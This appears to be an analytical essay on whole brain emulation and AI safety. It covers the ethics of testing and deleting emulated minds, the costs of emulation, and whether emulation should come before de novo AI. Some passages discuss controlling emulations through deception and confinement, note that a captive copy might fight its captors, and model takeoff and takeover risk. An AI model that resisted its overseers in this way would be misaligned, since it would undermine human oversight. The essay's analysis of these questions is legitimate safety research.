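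There will be flawed copies of Maria long before there is a perfect one. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of", and that researchers might not be allowed to switch them off. It is unclear whether researchers could store a damaged copy and try to make a better one. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also warned that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes, or might have a life not worth experiencing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared making the first conscious machines to engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. He said the machines would experience their defects and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

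Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how ordinary safety work could harm such a mind. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends the equivalent of millions of years in states like dreaming or psychosis while engineers adjust her. Once she can think clearly, they repeatedly trick her into believing that she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her brain and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. OpenMind then sells copies of her, including special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

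Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They also warn of harms that no human could imagine. OpenMind can't easily claim self-defence, because it chose to create the danger, and many of the Emmas it destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone.

The company might reply that it gives Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that buyers usually prefer the cheaper product, as they do with meat, so most Emmas would never get the pleasure. Even if they did, it wouldn't excuse the harm, just as doing someone a favour doesn't excuse stealing from them, and a happy later copy does nothing for an earlier one that suffered and no longer exists. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until they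 have dealt with these problems, though they don't think ethical alignment is impossible.

Emma is a generic brain with no settled values, so her makers have to give her some. A faithful copy of Maria would already have Maria's values, and could avoid the brainwashing and much of the suffering. It could not so easily avoid the deception, confinement and surveillance, because testers would still want to know whether it was trustworthy. This treatment is a safety problem as well as a moral one, because a perfect copy of a kind person would react to captivity as that person would, and kind people sometimes fight their captors.

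### Deletion, consent and ownership

Whether deleting a copy is like killing a person depends partly on how much it has changed since its last backup. Live Science reports Sandberg's idea of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only the memories it has formed since that backup. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues, about AI more generally, that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting one need not frustrate them. On this view, deleting an hour-old copy of Maria destroys very little, but the potential harm grows as the copies diverge and each gains something the other lacks.

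The paper allows for exceptions. A copy may be committed to its own continued existence, and if the ability to feel is what matters, each copy may count separately. Bradley and Saad side with common-sense morality, which holds that destroying a person usually wrongs them seriously. A copy of Maria made an hour ago also has forty years of memories and may very much want to go on living, so it would be hard to dismiss her death as a minor loss of data.

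Consent before the scan gives copies only limited protection. Maria might agree to be run as a series of short-lived working copies, and every copy would remember agreeing. But a copy that somebody else controls may have no way to withdraw later, unlike a patient in a medical trial. Volunteers who believe that they will survive as the copy have the most to fear from a bad owner. Ownership of the scan therefore matters as much as the original consent. Sandberg raised it as an unsettled question, along with whether an emulation has a right to run at the same speed as the rest of society. Voting rights are equally difficult. If every copy has a vote, a rich candidate can copy supporters the night before an election, and if copies have none, a large class of adults has no say in the laws it lives under.

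Chomanski thinks the remedy lies more in institutions than in individual virtue. He imagines a genie offering to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, on condition that one man gets a device that can change the child's personality or kill it at any moment. Chomanski would accept if people were perfectly just and refuse if they were sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so his answer depends largely on what stops them from abusing their power. He favours competing centres of authority over a monopoly, partly because someone who can get what they need from many independent sources is less vulnerable to any one of them.

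A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* doubts that any government would go on protecting people who cannot rebel. Emulations on private servers could not rise up against a bad government as citizens can, so the commenter expects the law to increasingly favour those with power. Competition between hosts would help only if emulations could move, and a host could neither withhold their files nor secretly keep a copy.

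Competition among hosts also makes reckless self-improvement harder to prevent, because an emulation that one host refuses to alter can go to another. A monopoly could forbid the evolutionary search everywhere, but it would then have power over every emulation. Governments might let emulations move freely between hosts and require a licence only for software that alters minds. Enforcing the licence would require computers secure against their own operators, which Eckersley said nobody builds.

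## Should emulation come before AI designed from scratch?

Emulated people could do AI research, so emulation would probably not be the last kind of AI to arrive. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. A world that develops emulation first therefore still has to survive the arrival of de novo AI.

Bostrom saw a reason to prefer that de novo AI come first. As Eth explains the argument, the brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, while de novo AI has no such limit and so will eventually be more powerful. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, emulation should add little danger when it arrives, because more capable AI will already be there to manage it. The world then goes through one dangerous transition instead of two. Salamon, Shulman and Eth replied that emulations would make the later arrival of de novo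 AI safer, perhaps by enough to justify the risk of a second transition.

### Comparing one transition with two

Suppose, for illustration, that de novo AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and that the arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk. If q is the risk from de novo AI that arrives after emulation, the total risk with emulation first is

0.05 + 0.95 × q

The later risk is multiplied by 0.95 because it only matters if the world has survived emulation. The total is below 30% only if q is below about 26%. If q is 20%, the total is 24%, and emulation first is the better order. If emulations don't help at all, q stays at 30% and the total rises to 33.5%.

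How much emulations have to help depends on how dangerous AI would have been without them.

| Risk if de novo AI comes first | Later AI risk must fall below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | Nearly half |
| 30% | 26.3% | About an eighth |
| 86% | 85.3% | Less than a hundredth |

The bottom row reflects a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The workshop's participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. Anyone that pessimistic should accept a 5% risk from emulation if having emulation first would even slightly improve the odds once de novo AI arrives.

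Bostrom accepted a version of this point. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's (2015) reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, he thought promoting emulation looked better to someone who is pessimistic about whether people can solve the problem of controlling AI, worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of many competing powers, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk was unclear once he included a second transition.

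Participants in the 2011 workshop were pessimistic about de novo AI, but their best guess was still that humanity should not speed up emulation research. The deciding consideration was that such research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which compares two orders of arrival and ignores the dates, so someone could want emulation to come first and still oppose hurrying it.

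### Four thousand years or twenty

Salamon's talk argued that emulations could give the leader in an AI race more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, it would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. According to Eth, Hanson similarly thought emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster than people, and sometimes a million times faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later dialogue, presents uploading as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because it would "simply" run those researchers faster.

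*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a top speed of about five times human speed, at which the four-year lead would give an emulation 20 subjective years. Speed is limited because every processor has to finish one step of the simulation before any can start the next, since neurons on one processor affect neurons on the others. Each step in the memo's model covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, so at N times human speed the processors have only 100/N microseconds to complete it.

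If the brain is spread over 20,000 graphics processors, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them at each step of the simulation. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for passing signals between processors. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations. At a thousand times, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a signal could hardly cross a large data centre.

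An emulation could run faster than five times human speed, though. The memo's design uses only as many processors as are needed to hold the brain in memory. Doubling the number would cut the calculation time to under six microseconds and might allow ten times human speed at twice the price, if the extra communication didn't cancel the gain. Simpler models of neurons would also help, since the memo estimates that detailed ones take roughly 100 times as much computing. But at a hundred times human speed, each step lasts only about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so Salamon's thousandfold speed would need a very different kind of computer.

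### Why one emulation needs thousands of processors

An emulation needs most of its hardware to simulate synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them, and updating each one 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. An H100, the Nvidia processor the memo uses as its unit, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ calculations of this kind per second, so the calculations alone would take about 200,000 H100s. Reading every synapse from memory that often would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

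Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the simulation's synapse updates change nothing. Software that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and less precise arithmetic would double the speed again. Simulating long-term plasticity roughly doubles the computation, but about 5,000 H100s could still handle it.

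Memory then becomes the limit, because the processors have to hold the state of every synapse, active or not. That takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation needs about 40,000 of them, at around $2 an hour each. The memo gets its lower estimates by deleting the weakest synapses.

| Synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
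| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| A large share | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The memo's central figure of $40,000 therefore depends on deletions that nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Removing the weakest half of Maria's synapses might do no harm, but such a systematic change could alter her character without anyone noticing. Because the emulation is valuable only if it is trustworthy, $80,000 may be the safer estimate.

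The figures are rough for other reasons too. The memo's author wrote the main argument, but Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed derivation. No one has published a test of a simulation spread over so many processors, and communication between them could add more overhead than the memo allows for. If an emulation has to track proteins and other molecules inside each synapse, it will need far more memory.

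Costs could also fall a long way. An emulation would need fewer chips if each had more memory. The memo also cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that about 10¹⁵ calculations per second could do the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times less than the simulation uses. One way to use less computation would be distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this should work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how their beliefs change over years. A distilled Maria would also have learned only to act like Maria, so the main argument for trusting an emulation wouldn't apply to her.

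### What a lead of a few years is worth

Twenty years of work might still be enough to make it better to develop emulation first. Suppose the risk from de novo AI starts at 30% and halves with every 20 extra years of thinking about safety. The next table counts only the years beyond those the leading group would have had anyway, and still assumes a 5% risk from emulation.

| Lead over rivals | Speed | Extra years of thinking | Later AI risk | Total risk |
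|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 times | 3,996 | About 0% | 5% |
| 4 years | 5 times | 16 | 17% | 21% |
| 1 year | 5 times | 4 | 26% | 30% |
| 6 months | 5 times | 2 | 28% | 32% |

On these assumptions, the leader needs to be about 11 months ahead to break even. The halving rate is invented, and the lead has to be longer if safety work is harder than that rate implies. The table shows that the original case relied heavily on the thousandfold speed, which made almost any lead long enough. At five times human speed, the length of the lead matters a great deal.

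The table also favors emulation by assuming that the front-runner keeps its lead. Bostrom similarly expected emulation to extend the front-runner's advantage, which might let that group develop AI with little disturbance. But a four-year lead in emulation only helps if rivals need emulations to build AI. A company that builds de novo AI directly isn't delayed by lacking them, and a thief who steals the emulations can catch up almost immediately.

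Emulation would also be expensive. Running 100 emulated researchers for four years at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $140 billion and occupy two million H100s. At the memo's rate of $200 an hour for a senior professional, the same money would buy 40 times as many hours from biological researchers. Emulations would be most valuable on problems that need a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last, because extra people can't replace speed there. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model, so nobody would choose the emulation unless they trusted it much more than the AI.

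### Whether speed favours safety

Faster thinking helps people who build dangerous AI as much as people who try to make AI safe. If both groups run at five times human speed, the same group still finishes first, but sooner.

Salamon illustrated her answer to this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke's premise is that as computers get more powerful, people can build AI with less understanding. Emulations speed up along with computers, so from their point of view the computers hardly improve. At five times human speed, those 18 months would feel like seven and a half years, and a three-month training run would feel like 15 months. In her 2011 abstract, Salamon concluded that emulated researchers would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour deep theoretical understanding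 over brute force.

This is a real advantage, but its size is unclear. Researchers waiting for a slow experiment may write more code instead of more theory, and a good theory of intelligence need not include a theory of how to make it safe. Alignment research also depends on experiments. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcripts, for example, and those reruns would have felt five times slower to emulated investigators.

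### Coordination and oversight

Emulations might also reduce the later risk by making it easier for rivals to agree. Salamon suggested that people who could live indefinitely, and had already been through one radical change, might take a longer view. Hanson thought emulations would probably be better coordinated and more focused on preparing for disasters. Eth adds that a well-coordinated group drawn from many cultures could approximate what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. But he points out that the world Hanson describes is far more competitive than ours, so companies in it might treat safeguards as a luxury.

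Cooperation is most plausible within a single project, where many workers could be copies of one person, as in Shulman's superorganisms. The dangerous races, however, are between projects, and a group that coordinates well internally may be a more formidable rival. Shulman's treaty inspection teams would address these races and need only a few emulations, while Hanson's wider social effects would need millions. The memo estimates that 1% of the world's AI computing power could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and about 50 a year later, which is enough for an inspection team but not for the effects Hanson describes.

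Salamon also hoped that fast emulations, run in many copies, could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AI. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would read 1,250 as an emulation running at five times human speed. A language model can write faster than that, and a company may run thousands of copies of it, so a few dozen emulations could check only a small sample of what the models did.

Another use Eth proposed for emulations was teaching AI human values by giving it more examples and feedback than biological people could. At $8,000 for each hour an emulation experiences, a one-minute judgement costs about $133, compared with about $3 from a well-paid professional. He also suggested connecting an AI to an emulated brain, so that the emulated person would supply the wishes and the AI would carry them out. The connection would be much easier to make in software than in living tissue, but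 the person would still be far slower than an AI working alone.

### Whether emulation would bring a slower takeoff

Someone who had talked to several participants in the 2009 workshop thought they favoured emulation mainly because they feared a fast takeoff. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in, say, days, which would leave no time to correct a mistake.

Eth expected a slower takeoff from emulation because the brain's messy design is hard to improve. He also noted that the first emulation would join seven billion other minds of about the same ability, none of which had taken over the world. Grace reports that Bostrom was less sure but saw two possible reasons for a slower takeoff. Emulations might use computers less efficiently, leaving less spare hardware for them to spread onto, or they might be only faster and more numerous than people, rather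 than better thinkers. A slower takeoff would give people more control, but it would also make several competing powers more likely. Grace doubted that a transition to emulation would be slower, because she saw an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress there. One such reason might be that an incomplete emulation cannot do part of a job, so emulations could go from useless to employable quite suddenly.

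A sudden takeover is much less likely if emulations take a lot of computing power to run. If the memo is right, all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Even at five times human speed, they would do only as much thinking as 10,000 people working around the clock. That could reduce the risk from emulation, and if that risk fell from 5% to 1%, developing emulation first would be better as long as the later AI risk fell below about 29%, instead of 26%.

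But expensive emulations would also do less to reduce the later risk from de novo AI. Bostrom thought the arrival of de novo AI would be less explosive in a world that already had many fast emulations, and that controlling AI would be easier if the controllers were closer to it in ability. Two thousand emulations would barely narrow that gap in ability. Cheap emulations could narrow it, but they would bring back the danger of sudden change, especially if computing became plentiful before neuroscientists finished their work. The argument made by Salamon, Shulman and Eth requires emulations to be rare enough at first to avoid sudden change, and then to become common enough to help before anyone builds de novo AI.

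### Emulation during an agreed halt

AGI will probably arrive before emulation, so developing emulation first, as Eth preferred, may never be an option. The discussion of *Digital people could make AI safer* includes this objection and the suggestion that the same neuroscience could be useful earlier, for instance in brain-computer interfaces that might help with alignment.

Emulation could still come between the first AGI and much more powerful AI. Salamon mentioned that a partly controlled AGI might help people build emulations, who would then develop more sophisticated AI. The memo argues that this would probably require a global halt to AI development, because emulations would take about a year to build even with the help of very capable AI. Without a halt, companies that already had better and cheaper AI would not wait for emulations.

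A halt to training new AI would weaken the objection about cost, because it would free computers for other work. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a tenth of which could run 500 emulations. The emulations could work on alignment, or researchers could study them as working examples of human values. The memo expresses scepticism about the second use, because researchers can already interview living people without killing them, and language models already contain a rich account of what people value. It also questions whether gradually making an emulation smarter would produce a trustworthy superintelligence, since much smaller changes to brain chemistry alter people's personalities.

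The memo then estimates what $100 million of emulation research before AGI would be worth. It assumes that the money would make emulations available 0.3 months earlier, because later AI would redo most of the work. This only matters if the halt would have collapsed during those nine days. If h is the chance of collapse per month, T is the 12 months needed to build an emulation and Δ is the time saved, the probability of that is about

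Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This probability peaks at 0.9% when h is 1/12, which corresponds to an average halt of one year. The memo uses 0.3% because the real h is unlikely to be the most favourable one. It multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that the world could sustain a halt in that case, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if the emulations arrive in time. The result is a reduction in existential risk of three in a million.

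For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, that amounts to 24,000 expected lives saved at about $4,000 each, which compares well with many charities. The memo's view that the investment is probably not cost-effective therefore depends on whether there are much better ways to spend money on the same risk. The memo also says a smaller investment of $10 million might be worthwhile, because the first few million would probably do the most good.

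The two 10% figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because they are guesses with almost no evidence behind them. Raising both to 30% would make the investment nine times as valuable. The estimate is also too generous because it counts the emulations as a success as soon as they exist. If they needed three years to do anything useful, the halt would have to last four years. With h at 1/12, the halt has a 37% chance of lasting one year and a 2% chance of lasting four.

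The estimate also assumes that the halt begins after AGI, with very capable AI still available to help build the emulations. If the halt began earlier, researchers would have to do most of the work themselves, perhaps over 25 years. Early funding would then matter more, because AI would not soon replace its results. If $100 million saved one of those 25 years, the best-case value of h would give a 1.5% chance that this made the difference. But people would have to expect the halt to last for decades, and biological alignment researchers would also have those decades to work.

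In either case, the money might be better spent on making the halt last. With h at 1/12, reducing the monthly chance of collapse by a tenth would raise the chance of the halt lasting a year from 37% to 41%. That increase is about four times the best-case gain from getting emulations nine days sooner, and reducing the chance of collapse would be useful even if nobody ever built an emulation.

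## Does emulation research produce neuromorphic AI on the way?

A team trying to emulate a person's brain has to learn a great deal about brains, and another developer could use that knowledge to build a neuromorphic AI before emulation succeeds. Bostrom calls this problem technology coupling. According to Eth, Bostrom reasons that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, because a push for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead. Eth calls this reasonable as a general rule.

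Neuromorphic AI and emulation share most of their inputs. In Eth's account, neuromorphic AI needs computing power and neuroscience. Emulation needs both too, and probably more computing power, because it has to simulate details that a neuromorphic design can skip. A neuromorphic team can also stop once it has a few principles that work, but those aren't enough for an emulation.

### How much coupling the case for emulation can survive

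Suppose again that the total risk of catastrophe is 24% if emulation comes first and 30% if de novo AI does, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk if it comes first. An effort to get emulation first ends in neuromorphic AI with probability p and otherwise succeeds. The risk is then

0.24 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p

This is below 30% only if p is below 6/26, or about 23%. That threshold changes a lot with the inputs, all of which are invented.

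| Total risk with emulation first | Risk with neuromorphic AI first | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 24% | 50% | 23% |
| 24% | 70% | 13% |
| 21.4% | 50% | 30% |
| 29.8% | 50% | 1% |

The last two rows use the totals for emulated researchers who think five times as fast as people and have a lead of four years or one year. With a one-year lead, emulation reduces the risk so little that almost any chance of neuromorphic AI cancels the gain.

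Few real efforts would settle the order of arrival so completely, since de novo AI will probably come first whatever emulation researchers do. If an effort adds a percentage points to the chance of emulation coming first and b points to the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first, both taken from de novo AI, the risk changes by

−0.06a + 0.20b

The effort is worthwhile only if b is less than 0.3a, so a rise of three percentage points in the chance of neuromorphic AI cancels a rise of ten in the chance of emulation. Eth set a stricter condition: he favoured speeding up emulation only if this did not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI would come first.

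### Why partial success may be the likely result

The 2026 essay against emulation research argues, in effect, that b is far larger than a. It calls such research "net-harmful by default", but agrees that a true human emulation would probably be worth its own risks. Its author is not a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as recently formed.

The argument's first premise is that progress will be gradual. Some features of a brain are much easier to study than others. The surface is easier to reach than the depths, common cell types are easier to characterise than rare ones, and a signal that lasts a millisecond is easier to measure than a change that takes a week. So far, no project has spent nearly all its time building a scanner and then collected all the data it needed at once, though one could. Modellers already have a fly's wiring and a rough account of its fast signals, but they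 still lack most of what they would need to make a model of the fly learn.

The next premise is that a partial emulation can be useful to AI developers long before it resembles a person. Developers could combine it with ordinary machine learning and train the result until it did something valuable. An emulation team that trains substitutes for the learning rules it can't measure would already have shown them how to combine the two.

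One commenter on the essay thought a sensible project would avoid the danger by starting with flies and mice, since an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it. The commenter expected even a scaled-up chimpanzee to have better values than a scaled-up language model. That might be true of a whole chimpanzee, but a developer who wanted only the intelligence could leave out the chimpanzee's social drives.

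The same commenter made a better objection, that AI companies don't need help from emulation research. If governments don't ban advanced AI research, companies will build superintelligence anyway, and if they do ban it, a leak from an emulation project matters much less. The author answered that people want emulations because they expect a human brain to do something important that AI still can't. If they are right, the project will have put that ability into a computer some time before it has emulated a complete person, and others can then use it. If AI research were banned, emulation research would be a way to keep discovering powerful algorithms under another name.

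This answer works well against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who want them for their character. Suppose AI already outperforms every human researcher, and a government wants an emulation of someone it trusts to check the AI's work. AI companies might then have little to gain from the brain's algorithms. So the danger from partial emulations should shrink as de novo AI overtakes the brain, which it has already done in some kinds of mathematics. But the brain still has advantages that companies would pay for, such as using little energy and learning throughout life.

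### Secrecy and copying without understanding

A government could try to prevent leaks by running one large, closed project that published nothing until it had a complete emulation. According to the essay, such a project would probably not stay closed, because people change jobs and take methods with them, and merely knowing that something is possible helps outsiders repeat it.

The number of people needed for emulation makes leaks more likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers just to process the tissue. If 1,000 people worked on a secret project for ten years, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of taking a crucial method elsewhere, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. People on large projects have kept secrets, but usually for a few years, and emulation would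 probably take decades without help from AGI.

A project might instead try to copy the brain without learning how it works, so that it would have no insights to leak. In 2019 Randal Koene, the founder of the emulation foundation Carboncopies, raised the worry that emulation research could reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Koene and Sandberg discussed this at a workshop and concluded that the findings might not help AI research very much. According to Wiley, this is because emulation depends on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons, which need not reveal the algorithms they carry out.

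Emulation research may help developers build neuromorphic AI even if it doesn't explain how the brain produces intelligence. It might not provide that explanation, since researchers can already record every number inside a language model and still have no good theory of its intelligence. But a method that can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one, which a developer can train without understanding it. An emulation must also reproduce how synapses change with experience, and a rule for that is a learning algorithm.

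Byrnes doubts that blind copying is practical. He points out that the fastest modern machine can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate a computer chip transistor by transistor, and he expects brains to be similar. He thinks a team would have to understand the brain's algorithms to make an emulation practical, and that anyone who understood them could build a brain-like AI first. That may be too strong, since the memo's central estimate is that 20,000 H100s could simulate every neuron at human speed or faster, if little below the level of cells and synapses matters. But at that level of detail the team would still need to know the learning rules.

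Leaving those rules out would be safer but would remove most of the benefit. The essay's author thinks a copy that was accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model. In the discussion of the essay, another participant suggested splitting hard problems into short jobs and giving each to a fresh copy of a trusted person. The author doubted that copies lasting two minutes or even half an hour could achieve much that way, but found five to ten hours just about plausible and thought a month would probably be enough. To work faithfully for a month, a copy would have to remember what it did last week, so it would need those rules, which are the mechanism AI developers would most like to have.

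Wiley also describes a concern from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk. Tallinn imagined an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, where emulations gain an advantage by giving up some of their humanity. If he is right, an emulation team could produce a dangerous mind without help from an AI company.

### Byrnes's case for mapping whole brains

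Byrnes mostly shares the essay's view of organisations that try to make complete human emulations. If he knew nothing else about an emulation project, he would guess that it did more harm than good. But he holds that guess weakly and would want to know what the project planned to measure, because some kinds of emulation research could teach people much more about human motives than about intelligence. He is especially enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of connections in brains.

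He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, so he expects a map of the whole brain to add little that would help anyone copy that algorithm. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, and researchers have catalogued which genes are active in each of its cell types.

A whole-brain map could save much time in studying the innate drives, because neuroscientists now study the thousands of neuron groups behind them only a few at a time. If a map showed that one group received signals from a region that detects faces and sent signals to neurons that control reward, that group would be a good candidate for a role in friendliness. A laboratory could then study it before the others. To identify compassion, researchers would still need a theory of what to look for, followed by experiments on living animals.

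Byrnes also argues that the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new, and that a connectome does not record this because it is a snapshot. It might show what an animal has learned, but language models are already extremely good at applying existing knowledge, so a mouse's knowledge would be of little use to their makers.

The elephantnose fish study suggests that the snapshot argument is only partly right. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the first demonstration that a static connectome can help researchers study learning. The circuit studied resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks an AGI could do without, so it may reveal little about general intelligence. But the method is not obviously limited to such circuits.

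Researchers are already studying the cortex for ideas that could improve AI. The stated aim of MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, is to revolutionise machine learning by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* describes a team that used MICrONS data to build a model that can switch between two ways of learning. One is backpropagation, the standard method in AI, which traces an error backwards through the network and adjusts every connection. The other is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together, and is much closer to what brains do. The team had not yet released its results, so it is unclear whether switching improves the model.

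This work supports each side a little. It shows that people who want better AI will use connectomes, which worries the essay's author. But the data came from 0.2% of one mouse's brain, which fits Byrnes's claim that anyone looking for the cortex's algorithm already has plenty of data.

Byrnes also argues that developers have little commercial reason to find out how compassion works, because they can build AGI without knowing. But AGI may require the learning algorithm, so somebody will probably look for it whatever safety researchers do. He complains that colleagues often publish an idea because alignment requires it, without noticing that building AGI requires it too.

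The essay calls connectomics less objectionable than other emulation research but does not accept the case for it. An emulation project would map the cortex along with everything else, and a published map would probably make partial emulations easier to build. The essay also argues that people should distrust proposals to accept a little acceleration of AI in return for a lot of progress on safety. Other researchers have made such trades with bad results, and their funders couldn't tell the good trades from the bad. People who can't tell the difference should avoid these trades, even if some are good. Byrnes replied that this is a reason for suspicion but can't replace examining the particular proposal. He thinks safety researchers should be very reluctant to speed up AI, but willing to do it for a large enough benefit.

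The essay and Byrnes also disagree about when AGI will arrive. The essay considers it more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so leaked algorithms could waste decades of preparation. Byrnes thinks it will probably arrive sooner. But short timelines weaken his own proposal, because he expects a bare-bones human connectome around 2040 or 2050, and researchers would then need years to interpret it. A mouse connectome could provide useful evidence earlier, since mice have many of the same evolutionarily old brain regions.

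Byrnes has the better argument about priorities, at least for work on the hypothalamus and brainstem. A funder worried about the cortex could pay to map those regions first. They take up less than a tenth of the human brain, so mapping them would also be cheaper, though it would miss some of the connections through which drives shape what the cortex learns.

### Eth's nanoscale probes

Eth proposed weakening the link between emulation research and neuromorphic AI with a different instrument, nanoscale neural probes. Large numbers of these devices, still hypothetical in 2017, would sit inside a living brain and record activity in parts of individual cells. He thought emulation was unlikely without them. Computation happens within a neuron's branches as well as between neurons, which communicate through about ten common neurotransmitters, some 200 less common chemicals and local electric fields.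 Microscopes that need dead tissue can't show these processes at work, and MRI is far too coarse.

Neuromorphic AI needs such detail less, so probes would speed up emulation more. They would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI, a possible reason to avoid them. Eth argued that a push of a few years is more likely to change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first, because the two are similar technologies and would probably arrive close together. De novo AI might arrive much earlier or much later than either.

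Whether this works depends on how likely de novo AI is to be just ahead. Suppose that probes let the brain-based routes overtake de novo AI when it is just ahead, and that when the brain-based routes lead, neuromorphic AI arrives before emulation 80% of the time without probes but only 40% of the time with them. In the table's first case, de novo AI has a 60% chance of being far ahead, 10% of being just ahead and 30% of being behind. In the second, which is closer to how things look in 2026, the chances are 95%, 4% and 1%. The last column uses the same risks as before.

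| Case | De novo first | Neuromorphic first | Emulation first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race, no probes | 70% | 24% | 6% | 34.4% |
| Open race, probes | 60% | 16% | 24% | 31.8% |
| De novo far ahead, no probes | 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 30.1% |
| De novo far ahead, probes | 95% | 2% | 3% | 30.2% |

In an open race, probes make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first, as Eth hoped. When de novo AI is far ahead, probes make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first and raise the total risk very slightly. The proposal made more sense in 2017 than it does now.

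Byrnes's point about snapshots implies another problem with probes. If a map of dead tissue is fairly safe because it doesn't show learning, then a device that records synapses changing in a living brain is much less safe. It would supply the data that emulation lacks, but that data would be just as useful for building a neuromorphic AI. Eth worried about neuroscience getting too far ahead of probes, but probes might also be the fastest way to advance the dangerous part of neuroscience.

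His broader advice holds up better. He preferred speeding up safeguards to slowing down risky technologies, because fewer people work on safeguards, so one more person makes a bigger difference. Campaigns to slow research also risk a backlash, and if they persuade only the cautious researchers, the less cautious ones will continue the work. Mapping the brain's innate drives fits this advice at least as well as work on probes does.

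### How much AI has learned from brains

If AI developers have learned little from brains so far, there may be less to fear from emulation research. The memo includes a survey of how many major deep learning innovations drew directly on neuroscience. Neural networks themselves began with an idea from biology. On a generous count, neuroscience accounts for about 20% of the innovations over the field's whole history, but only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five.

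Even the famous examples of neuroscience inspiring AI are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, the method of learning from prediction errors that Byrnes sees in the brain, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics. Nearly ten years later, neuroscientists found dopamine signals that matched it. Convolutional networks were partly inspired by the visual cortex, but they reuse the same connection strengths across the whole image, which real neurons can't do. The memo cites Gershman's 2024 argument that in the standard examples, ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience.

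The survey is part of an estimate of how far $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward:

acceleration = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ a year's relevant neuroscience spending) × 1 year

The central figures are 3% and 7%, which give 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high versions give 0.2 and 4 days. The memo's table labels these as days per year of the AI timeline, but the length of the timeline cancels out, so they are totals. The calculation comes from one of the appendices, which the memo describes as less polished than the main text.

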